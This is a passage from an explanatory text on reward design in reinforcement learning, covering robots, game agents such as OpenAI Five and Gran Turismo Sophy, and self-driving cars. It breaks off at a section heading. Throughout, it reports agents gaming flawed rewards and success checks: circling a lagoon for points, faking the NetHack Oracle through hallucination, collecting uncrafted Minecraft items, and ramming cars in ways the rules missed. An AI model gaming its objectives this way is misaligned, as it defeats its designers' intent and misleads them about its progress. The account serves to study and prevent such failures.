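The body-height term falls quickly as the robot drops below its target height. A robot 5 centimetres too low receives 0.61 of the full reward for that term, and a robot 10 centimetres too low receives 0.14. The action-rate term squares each change in a command, so sudden changes incur a larger penalty than gradual ones. Changing a command by 0.4 at once gives a penalty of 0.16 before weighting, while four changes of 0.1 give a total of 0.04.

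Designers write even simple reward terms in different ways. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), the joint-limit penalty is 10 times the overshoot in radians, so exceeding a limit by 0.01 radians gives a penalty of 0.1. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), each joint outside its range adds a penalty of 10, regardless of the overshoot. The fixed penalty deters small violations more strongly, but it doesn't distinguish a joint that is nearly back in range from one that is far outside. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) penalizes torque only from half of each motor's limit, so ordinary effort is not penalized.

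The air-time term can be a reward or a penalty, because long steps can correct shuffling on one robot but be a fault on another. Rudin and colleagues rewarded steps longer than 0.5 seconds, while the humanoid reward in *SSR* (2026) penalizes steps longer than 0.4 seconds.

### Falling early and standing still

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for reaching its goal, with no extra penalty for a fall, which ends the episode. Falling at step 5 gives a return of −5, while walking 200 steps to the goal gives −200 + 100 = −100, so the robot does better by falling immediately. A real reward function can create the same incentive early in training, when the robot jerks its joints and tracks its command badly, so its penalties exceed its rewards at almost every step.

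In this example, a fall penalty above 95 makes the successful walk better than falling at step 5. A survival bonus of 1 per step also works because it cancels the running cost, so the fall totals 0 and the walk totals 100. Published humanoid rewards often use both. *CLOT* (2026) uses a survival bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 200 for ending early, so by weight one fall cancels 1,000 steps of the bonus. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty weight of 10, and *HERO* (2026) uses 250.

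The effective size of these figures depends on the surrounding code. Many programs multiply the whole reward by the time between decisions, which is 0.02 seconds in *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*. This keeps returns comparable when the designer changes how often the policy acts, but it shrinks one-time rewards and penalties. With a 0.02-second interval, a fall penalty of 200 subtracts only 4.

The program also has to distinguish episodes that end in a fall from those that end at a time limit. *HERO* exempts time-outs from its penalty. Rudin and colleagues' robots could not predict the cutoff because they could not observe how much time was left. At each time-out, the researchers therefore added the learner's estimate of the reward it would have earned by continuing. This raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%.

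A robot that receives a survival bonus can learn to stand still. Suppose it gets a reward of 2 per step for staying upright, and walking adds a reward of 0.5 but an energy penalty of 0.8. Standing still then gives a total of 2 and walking gives 1.7, so the robot does best by never moving. Lowering the bonus doesn't help, because the robot receives it whether it walks or stands. Walking gives a higher total only if the reward for walking exceeds the 0.8 penalty.

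The size of the survival bonus matters once walking carries a risk. Suppose the walking reward is raised to 1, so that a walking robot earns 2.2 per step, but a beginner has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing forever is worth 2/0.01 = 200, and walking is worth 2.2/(1 − 0.99²), or about 111. Without the bonus, standing is worth 0 and walking about 10. A large bonus can therefore keep a robot from practising walking, even though it was meant to make walking possible.

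Under the G1 reward, a robot that stands still, upright and at the target height, earns 1.8 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.05 = 4.35 per time step at the start of training, before penalties. The forward-speed term adds at most 1. A good walker also earns the 4.35, but a robot still learning to walk risks losing it whenever it takes a step. Mestres and colleagues also included terms for stride length and for lifting each foot on schedule, which favour stepping over standing, and they tripled the weight on forward speed during training.

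In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) designed the reward formulas to give a robot little or nothing for standing still. Their robot has to match a goal acceleration $g$ with its own acceleration $\alpha$, and the reward is $g^2 - (\alpha - g)^2$. This equals $\alpha(2g - \alpha)$, which is zero for a stationary robot. Without the $g^2$, the reward would never be positive, so a robot could gain by ending the episode. A separate term rewards holding the commanded speed and measures error relative to that speed. A robot that stands still therefore earns 2% of this term whether the command is fast or slow. Under the 2021 formula, it would earn 37% at a command of 0.5 metres per second.

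In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk at close to that speed from about 13 minutes of experience each. Bohlinger and Peters also stiffened the joints and trained on mirrored copies of each step. Their comparisons isolate the effects of those two changes but not the effect of the reward, so its contribution is unknown.

### When a height cutoff defines the task

Ending the episode when the robot falls saves computing time and simplifies learning, but the rule can also define part of the task. Dharna and colleagues recount how Batra and colleagues discovered this while searching for as many different humanoid gaits as possible. They classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and a share of zero seemed impossible for a robot moving along the floor.

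Without the rule that ended an episode when the torso dropped too low, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground. In an earlier, similar search, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

Neither search's objective required using the feet. The humanoid's height cutoff had enforced this indirectly, by making every alternative too short to score well. The slide was a welcome surprise to Batra and colleagues, who wanted variety, but someone who wanted a walking robot would have called it a loophole. The cutoff also rules out any useful behaviour that passes through a low position.

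### Staged rewards for grasping and stacking

Manipulation tasks break into stages, and designers usually give larger rewards for later stages. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 150 steps. At each step, the arm received a reward of 0.125 when its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

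A robot arm rewarded only for stacking bricks learned nothing. Adding a reward for lifting taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a further reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it never went on to stack. It solved the task only when two of the rewards increased gradually, one as the fingers approached the brick and the other as the held brick approached the stacking position.

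Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's height at the wrong point. A point on the underside, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the brick never leaves the table. In another, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible.

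A third agent picked up the brick but kept holding it instead of stacking it, because it would lose the lifting reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. Suppose the arm holds the brick with 50 steps left. Continuing to hold it earns 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. Suppose an attempt to stack it takes 10 steps that earn no reward, then earns 1 for each of the remaining 40 steps if it works and nothing if it fails. The attempt has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 31% of the time, which an agent early in training rarely achieves. The problem arises because the agent earns reward for every step it stays in a good state, whereas a potential-based term would reward it only for reaching that state.

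The smooth term for approaching the stacking position doubles the reward the arm can get for holding the brick without stacking it, from 0.25 to 0.5 per step. The term still helps, presumably because it brings the brick to a place where a small random movement may complete the stack.

Popov and colleagues also tried to rely less on shaping. When every episode began with the brick already in the gripper, the arm could learn to stack from the success reward alone, and the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps. They therefore proposed starting some episodes of the full task partway through. The designer must then supply suitable starting states, either by hand, from a demonstration or from an earlier policy.

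### Changing weights and gating terms

Designers often begin training with weak penalties so that the robot can learn the task before it has to perform it neatly. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* increases the weight of the penalty on jerky arm commands from −0.01 to −0.5. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) raised all their penalties as episodes grew longer. They argued that this made exploration much simpler. Their reward needed fewer than ten terms, while earlier humanoid rewards often had more than twenty.

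A schedule adds more settings to tune, and episode length measures only survival. A robot that has learned to stand but not to walk would have long episodes, so it would face the full penalties before it took its first steps. Changing the weights during training also makes returns from different stages hard to compare. As with a changing potential, stored steps can carry outdated rewards, which matters for the algorithms that Seo and colleagues used because they learn from stored steps.

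Another remedy is to gate a term so that it applies only under some condition. *HERO* rewards foot air time only when the commanded speed is above 0.1, since a robot told to stand should not march on the spot. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) has a similar gate, plus a separate reward for foot contact when the command is close to zero. Its air-time reward counts the time one foot has been in the air or the time the other has been on the ground, whichever is shorter, so hopping with both feet at once gets no reward.

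In the stand-still example, gating the bonus of 2 on following the command would leave a stationary robot with nothing and a walking robot with 1.7. But a robot that had learned to balance but not yet to walk would also earn nothing, which brings back the sparse reward the bonus was meant to fix. Some gates also depend on conditions the robot can influence, such as whether the brick is in the gripper, while others depend on conditions it can't change, such as the speed its operator commands. Popov and colleagues gated the smooth stacking reward on a grasp, so a robot wrongly detected as grasping the brick could earn that reward too.

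### Imitating recorded motion

A designer can replace many style terms with a recording of the desired movement. The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* has five terms for matching the recording, which cover the height of the robot's root and the position, rotation and velocities of its body parts. The only other terms are a survival reward and penalties for jerky actions and joint limits. The position term is $\exp(-e^2/0.3^2)$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error in metres, so an error of 10 centimetres earns 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

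Motion imitation requires a suitable recording of each movement, adapted to the robot's body. It also does not enforce separate limits that the designer cares about. Mestres and colleagues trained a G1 to squat and crawl by imitating human motion. They also required its body to stay above 0.4 metres when squatting, and its body and head to stay below 0.2 metres when crawling. Policies trained on the imitation reward alone broke these rules.

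### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty subtracts reward when the robot breaks a rule, so the best policy still breaks the rule whenever doing so earns more than the penalty takes away. A constraint sets a limit that extra task reward cannot offset. Mestres and colleagues maximise the task reward subject to $V_1 \le 0$, where $V_1$ is the expected sum of a safety signal over an episode. In the basic version, the signal is $1 - \delta/N$ for each unsafe step and $-\delta/N$ for each safe step, where $N$ is the number of steps and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. With 500 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, the robot may average at most one unsafe step per 5,000, so at most one episode in ten contains an unsafe step.

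Their algorithm first computes an ordinary update to the policy, using the standard method PPO (proximal policy optimization). It then applies the closest update $\xi$ that satisfies

$$\alpha V_1 + \nabla V_1 \cdot \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where $\nabla V_1 \cdot \xi$ is the predicted change in safety cost and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If the policy is comfortably safe, $V_1$ is negative and the update may increase the cost a little. If the policy is already unsafe, the update has to reduce the cost.

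With this method, the G1 kept to the height limits while squatting and crawling. When walking, it violated its limits on height, tilt and balance far less often than under ordinary PPO, and eventually earned a comparable task reward. Mestres and colleagues also tried PPO with a range of penalty weights on the squatting task. With a well-chosen weight, PPO matched the constrained method in safety and performance, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. For a small drone avoiding obstacles, PPO with penalties was less safe but earned a higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable.

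The constraint's main advantage is therefore that it saves a search for the right weight. It needs a second network to estimate safety costs, and its mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to these experiments because the theory requires more sampled episodes and smaller updates than they used. Constraining the probability of a violation directly tended to stall learning, so the experiments used a smoother per-step cost, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. For a 500-step episode, the resulting upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The measured safety was much better than this bound.

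The constrained humanoid still trained on all 19 weighted terms. The designers had replaced the weights on a few safety limits with constraints, but they had to balance speed, posture, stride and smoothness by hand.

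## Shaped rewards and exploits in game agents

Video games already keep score, so researchers don't have to write a reward from scratch as robot designers do. By convention, researchers trained agents on the in-game score in a popular collection of Atari games, and they later did the same in other games. But game designers write scores for people, who know that the aim of a race is to win it and that the points along the way are extras, while an agent receives only the points.

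### Why the score misleads

An agent can sometimes reach a higher game score when it is trained on a reward other than the score itself. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues showed this for NetHack in *Motif* (2023). They asked Llama 2, a language model, to compare pairs of the game's short on-screen messages, such as "The door opens", and pick the one that looked more like progress. They then trained a network on half a million of these pairs to give each message a numerical reward.

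An agent trained only on this reward scored higher than one trained on the score itself. Each new level brought points and gold, so the score-trained agent hurried down the stairs and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained only on this reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards scored highest.

The agents that stayed on the early levels in the 2021 NetHack competition had failed in the opposite way under the same score. The game awards points immediately for a kill or a new level, but the consequences of being too weak or too cautious appear thousands of moves later, if at all.

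### Rewards that renew themselves

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016 a team including Dario Amodei used it in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after a boat knocked them over. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

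Suppose a course has 40 targets worth 100 points each and takes two minutes to finish. A boat that races the course earns about 33 points per second until it finishes. A boat that stays in the lagoon and hits three targets every eight seconds earns 37.5 points per second for as long as the game lasts. The scoring rate in the lagoon doesn't have to be much higher than on the course, because finishing the race also stops the scoring.

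The agent outscored human players, so someone had to watch the boat to notice the problem. Dharna and colleagues add that reading the reward function would not have been enough either, because the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. They don't report a fix, but rewarding each target only once per lap would have removed the loop.

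The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage to an enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, let their shields recover and then attack again. If a unit has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, killing it earns 150, while each extra round of waiting and shooting adds another 50.

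The researchers saw this in the agents' play and patched it. Potential-based shaping would also have removed the exploit. If the potential is the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agent loses about as much reward when a shield regrows as it gains by shooting it down again.

NetHack's early levels similarly let an agent keep collecting points. Weak monsters keep appearing there, and each is worth a few points, while descending risks death, which ends the episode. The competition ranked agents by score, so staying on the early levels was a good way to place well. The NetHack Learning Environment, the software most researchers use, also has tasks that reward one achievement once, such as reaching the third level. An agent cannot collect these rewards repeatedly, but they are very sparse. In the experiments of Klissarov and colleagues, agents trained only on the reward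 for reaching the third or fourth level never got there.

### Rewards for novelty

When a game's own rewards are this rare, researchers often add an intrinsic reward for novelty. The programmer Whidden tried this in Pokémon Red with a program that kept a library of shrunken screenshots. At each step it compared the current screen with the library, and if it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

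At first this worked well, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outside. Then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found animated water, animated flowers and people walking about there, and their combinations kept producing screens that the library did not contain. For example, three people who can each stand on any of 30 squares can be arranged in about 24,000 ways, even without counting the water and flowers. The agent therefore earned more reward, with less effort, by standing still than by walking to the next town.

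Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the idea that an agent rewarded for surprise would sit forever in front of a television showing random static. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. But a high threshold can also deny the reward for a new place that looks like an old one.

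Dharna and colleagues also consider fixing this by giving the agent a description of the screen ("flowers") instead of its pixels. Flowers would then no longer be novel after the first look. But the agent might find some other source of endless variety in the descriptions, and the designer may struggle to identify it in a more complicated environment.

Klissarov and colleagues limited repetition by dividing the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. The second appearance earned an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so an agent that repeated one message endlessly would collect only about 1.2 times the first reward in total.

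### Events that never happened

Rewarding an achievement requires code that detects it, and that code can be wrong. Two of the strangest cases come from agents with a lot of human knowledge built in.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent to imitate people in online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reward was still sparse, because human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

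The reward could also encourage the wrong behavior without any bug. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down. But the agent then leaves behind its crafting table, which it needs to make the next item, a stone pickaxe. The experiment ran for about six days and collected 1.4 million episodes, which also gave the agent many chances to find a bug.

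The agent found a loophole in the recipe book. If a player clicks on an item there and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, and the game doesn't record a crafting event. Because the reward was based on the inventory, the agent was rewarded for a crafting table it didn't have, and it couldn't make a pickaxe without one. The researchers think this is the main reason why training from their general imitation model failed even at the first steps towards a pickaxe.

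Training worked when it started from a model that had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games, in which players nearly always make a table and simple tools. The bug was still there, but this agent was already making real tools, which led to larger rewards later. Checking for the game's own crafting events would have fixed the bug.

In the NetHack case, a character called the Oracle lives several levels down. The task gives a reward of 50 for reaching her, and no earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with their intrinsic reward and reached a success rate of about 30% (Dharna and colleagues later reported 40%). But when they inspected the agent's behaviour, they found it almost never left the first level.

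It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. Other monsters now look like random characters from elsewhere in the game.
3. Find a monster and stay next to it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

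The task counted as complete because the success check tested for the Oracle's symbol near the agent and did not account for the hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still did well, though its success rate was lower.

Rewording the language model's instructions also changed the agent's behavior, although the meaning stayed almost the same. The agent then went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. A designer could hardly have predicted this from reading the two prompts, and rewording is not a dependable fix, since the faulty check remains.

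Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless alone produce bad behaviour together. The task reward's check was faulty from the start, but the reward was harmless alone mainly because agents trained only on it made too little progress to exploit the fault. Adding the intrinsic reward produced an agent capable of exploiting it. The details of the intrinsic reward may also have contributed, since two of the messages it scored highest offered the player a corpse to eat.

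### Gaps in the environment

In the remaining cases, the agents achieved what the reward measured, but by means the designers had assumed were impossible. For example, StarCraft agents handed their battles to the game's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was on track. Rewards rose whether the agents or the built-in AI fought the battles, so the team discovered the trick only when they looked at how the agents were winning.

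In 2020 Baker and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In early versions the playing area had no edge. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it.

The teams then developed strategies that the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves in rooms, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the agents learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Seekers pushed a box up to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed onto the box and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the floor. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through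 the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. Letting agents apply the force only while standing on the floor would have prevented the surfing, but such fixes cover only the errors someone has already seen.

A simulator that is a neural network can have errors that no programmer introduced. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely within its predictions. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make a fireball fade as it formed. Neither happens in the real game. Such a policy does well in the learned model but fails outside it, because it leads to situations where the model's predictions are wrong.

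### Why better explorers find more exploits

An agent can't learn to use a loophole that it never reaches. Suppose an exploit takes four unusual steps in a row, and an agent has a 1% chance of taking each one. It will complete the sequence about once in 100 million episodes, so it will almost certainly miss the exploit in a training run of a million episodes. If a better exploration method raises each chance to 10%, the agent will find the exploit about 100 times in a run of the same length, and the learning algorithm can then reinforce it.

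The hallucination trick fits this description. A weak agent dies before a yellow mold turns up, or attacks the monster it should leave alone. Neither the agent trained only on the task reward nor the earlier algorithms that researchers tried on the task found the trick. Box surfing also came late, because it was useful only against hiders skilled enough to build shelters and lock the ramps.

If older agents found no loopholes in an environment, that is therefore weak evidence that it has none. Some researchers now use exploring agents to find bugs in games before players do.

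Better agents don't always behave worse, however. Much depends on whether the exploit earns more reward than the intended solution. Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners earned more than racing well, so a better learner would only have circled more efficiently. The phantom items in Minecraft gave quick rewards but blocked everything that came later. An agent that could already make real tools earned more by ignoring the phantom items, and Dharna and colleagues suggest that it would abandon the trick even if it found it again. More skill can therefore lead an agent away from an exploit that is merely easy, but designers have to change the reward or the environment to remove one that earns more than the intended behaviour.

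### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game largely by playing against itself for ten months. The developers wrote the program's reward at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only small changes afterwards. Much of the reward was shaping, as its main terms show.

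| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
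| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The reward for a kill is −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own. The negative term keeps the total from growing too large. A designer who sets each weight separately can easily miss this kind of overlap.

Changes in a hero's health move the reward by up to 2, and each point of health counts for more when the hero has less left. By the published formula, falling from full health to 90% lowers the reward by about 0.1, and falling from 10% to zero lowers it by about 0.44. Healing restores the reward lost to damage, so a hero gains nothing by getting hurt and recovering. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero is rewarded for gaining gold but not penalized for losing it.

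With these weights, a hero that collects 1,000 gold early in a game earns a reward of 6, more than the 5 for winning. OpenAI Five could have learned to pursue gold instead of wins, much as the boat learned to circle a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. Three adjustments shaped what it learned instead.

**Subtracting the other team's rewards.** The program subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, neither gets any net reward for it. The opponent can also attack the base and end the game, whereas no opponent in CoastRunners could force the boat out of its lagoon. This competition is probably a large part of why such a dense reward did so little harm.

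**Shrinking rewards over time.** Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events would otherwise dominate learning. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. After 40 minutes, the reward for a unit of gold is 13% of what it was at the start.

**Sharing rewards within the team.** A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, mixes a hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$:

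$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, then at $\tau = 0$ that hero keeps it all, at $\tau = 0.5$ it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1, and at $\tau = 1$ everyone gets 0.2. The designers eventually wanted full sharing, because the team wins or loses together. But low values of $\tau$ worked better early in training, because they made it easier to learn which of a hero's own actions had led to reward.

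Dota has three paths, or lanes, between the bases, and the agents began to move as a group of five in a single lane. This earned quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes, so the team assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison suggested that the penalty had made little difference. Without such comparisons, terms like this tend to stay in the reward permanently.

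Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version with a reward only for winning or losing. With the usual discounting horizon of about three minutes, a win half an hour away counts for about 0.005% of its value, so they extended the horizon to an hour. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for that program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. It needed much more experience than the shaped agent and played worse early in the game. Shaping was therefore not necessary for learning, at least up to that level, but it greatly reduced the computation needed.

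An accident showed that the shaped reward still did not exactly match winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. The team believes training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same in both versions.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although people abandoned 3,140 of those they lost. It played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Twenty-nine human teams beat it, and researchers have since trained opponents to beat a particular agent.

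### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race fairly

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, had to satisfy human referees as well as win. The racing game Gran Turismo Sport has vague rules against causing collisions, so officials called stewards judge each case. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, the first versions could barely keep the car on the road, but a year and a half later Sophy was faster than any human player.

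*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives its agent's reward in full. The main term is progress, the distance in metres that the car has advanced along the centre line since the last decision a tenth of a second earlier. This term alone would encourage the car to cut corners across the grass, so the designers gave no reward for progress while the car was off the course. They also subtracted a penalty equal to the time off course multiplied by the square of the speed, so a car off the course at 200 kilometres an hour loses four times as much as one at 100 for the same time.

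On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, squaring the speed made the off-course penalty extremely large. The team used plain speed there and doubled the penalty at the first and last chicanes, sharp bends that are easy to cut. In solo laps on another track, removing the penalty reduced the share of clean laps from 98% to 90% and slowed the agent by about 0.6 seconds per lap, so the penalty helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as legally.

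An agent rewarded only for progress had no reason to overtake, because it could follow a fast opponent and earn reward for distance without risking a crash by passing. Wurman and colleagues added a passing bonus proportional to the ground the agent gained on each nearby car, and an equal penalty for ground it lost. If Sophy gains ten metres and then drops back ten, the two terms cancel, apart from a small effect of discounting. The designers chose this symmetry, which the 1998 bicycle rider's reward lacked, so that the agent could not profit from passing the same car again and again.

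Collisions were harder to handle, and Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes three attempts. At first the team penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The agent braked too early and gave way when other cars came near. In an experiment with very large penalties, it pulled over, let all the other cars pass and then drove alone.

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agents found gaps in every version and learned to hit other cars in ways that the rules did not cover. The team discovered this just over a week before a public event in July 2021, in a test race against skilled drivers from the game's developer. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them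 aggressively, and the drivers said that stewards would disqualify the agents from a real race.

For the final reward, the team combined both ideas:

- a small penalty for any contact, regardless of blame;
- a penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed;
- on Sarthe, a further penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

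The first term has no exceptions to exploit, and it is small enough not to keep the agent off the road. The other two penalise clear cases more heavily. A bump at a speed difference of 10 metres per second carries 25 times the penalty of one at 2 metres per second.

The reward was only part of the solution. By then the agent had also become a better driver and could race close to other cars without touching them. Its training opponents mattered too. Agents that had practised only against the game's slower built-in AI caused many collisions, and agents that had practised against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from everyone, so Sony AI picked a mixture of opponents by hand.

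Sophy lost the July event to four top human drivers, 86 points to 70, and won the October rematch 104 to 52. But in the October race on Sarthe, stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact and the human drivers one.

The team used several rounds of tests to choose which agent to enter, rather than relying on reward alone. Wurman and colleagues explain that training produced thousands of saved policies, each slightly better at some skills and worse at others. Programs filtered these by lap time, collisions and time off course, then tested those that passed in set situations such as crowded starts. A committee studied the results and watched videos. The remaining candidates raced each other and then raced human test drivers, whose impressions counted in the decision.

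Since then, researchers have used language models to write reward code for Gran Turismo, a job that the Sophy team did by hand.

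## Self-driving rewards and eight checks for flaws

The reward for a self-driving car has many of the same terms as Gran Turismo Sophy's, such as progress and collisions, plus others for traffic rules and comfort. The balance between them matters more on a road, because it determines how much crash risk the car will take to complete a trip. Researchers do most of this training in simulation, and many use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city and highway driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers based on CARLA. Two other simulators, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic.

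### The usual terms

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use one in a real car. The table shows their reward, which the program computes ten times a second. The car's speed in metres per second is $v$, the angle between the car and its lane is $\alpha$, the distance in metres from the line the car should follow is $e$, and $C$ is a weight that differs from term to term.

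| Term | Reward | Weight $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.25 for reaching a waypoint | Fixed |
| Speed | $0.00025 \times \max(\cos\alpha, 0)$ per step at 2.5 m/s or more | Fixed |
| Lane centring | $C(-e + 0.05\,\exp(0.5 - e))$ per step | Up to 0.0025 |
| Lane direction | $C\cos\alpha$ per step when facing against the lane, a tiny reward otherwise | Up to 0.025 |
| Comfort | $-C$ per step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | Up to 0.01 |
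| Collision | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | Up to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | Up to 1 |
| Red light | $-C$ for crossing the stop line | Up to 1 |

At the highest weight, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 2, which equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints. With waypoints about five seconds apart, that is roughly 40 seconds of driving. The comfort penalty for braking hard for one second is at most 0.1, so it shouldn't stop the car from braking to avoid a crash.

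Many earlier rewards instead had a term for matching a target speed. In a 2020 reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, this term is

$$1 - \frac{|v - v^*|}{40},$$

with speeds in kilometres per hour. Hand-written rules set the target $v^*$ from the traffic lights and obstacles ahead, so it falls to zero at a red light. This gives the agent detailed feedback at every step. But as Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, point out, it also rewards the rules' decisions as if they were optimal, so the agent may never learn to drive better than the rules.

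### Standing still and crashing on the way

A reward made only of penalties can teach a car not to move. In 2023 Lu and colleagues trained a car with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and no reward for progress. Jaeger and colleagues note that standing still forever would be optimal under this reward if the surrounding traffic reacted to the car. Lu's car learned to drive because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and because the surrounding cars replayed recorded movements and would crash into it if it stood in their way.

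Rewarding a target speed can have a similar effect. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a popular CARLA planner whose reward resembles the 2020 one, and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for five, and the target speed on green is 30 kilometres per hour. Under the formula above, a stationary car earns 1 per step on red and 0.25 on green. It collects 312.5 of a possible 350 per cycle, or 89%, without risking a crash. Many of the agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached them, presumably so that the lights would turn red before they arrived.

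The opposite failure is a progress reward that outweighs the crash penalty. In the paper that introduced CARLA in 2017, the car earned 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour it gained in speed. It lost 2 for moving fully onto the pavement or into the oncoming lane, and 0.00002 for each unit of new collision damage. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as in the analysis below, the penalty for wrecking the car is 0.00002, far less than the reward for one metre of progress. A crash lowers the agent's total reward mainly by ending the episode, which removes the reward for the rest of the route.

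### Eight checks and what they found

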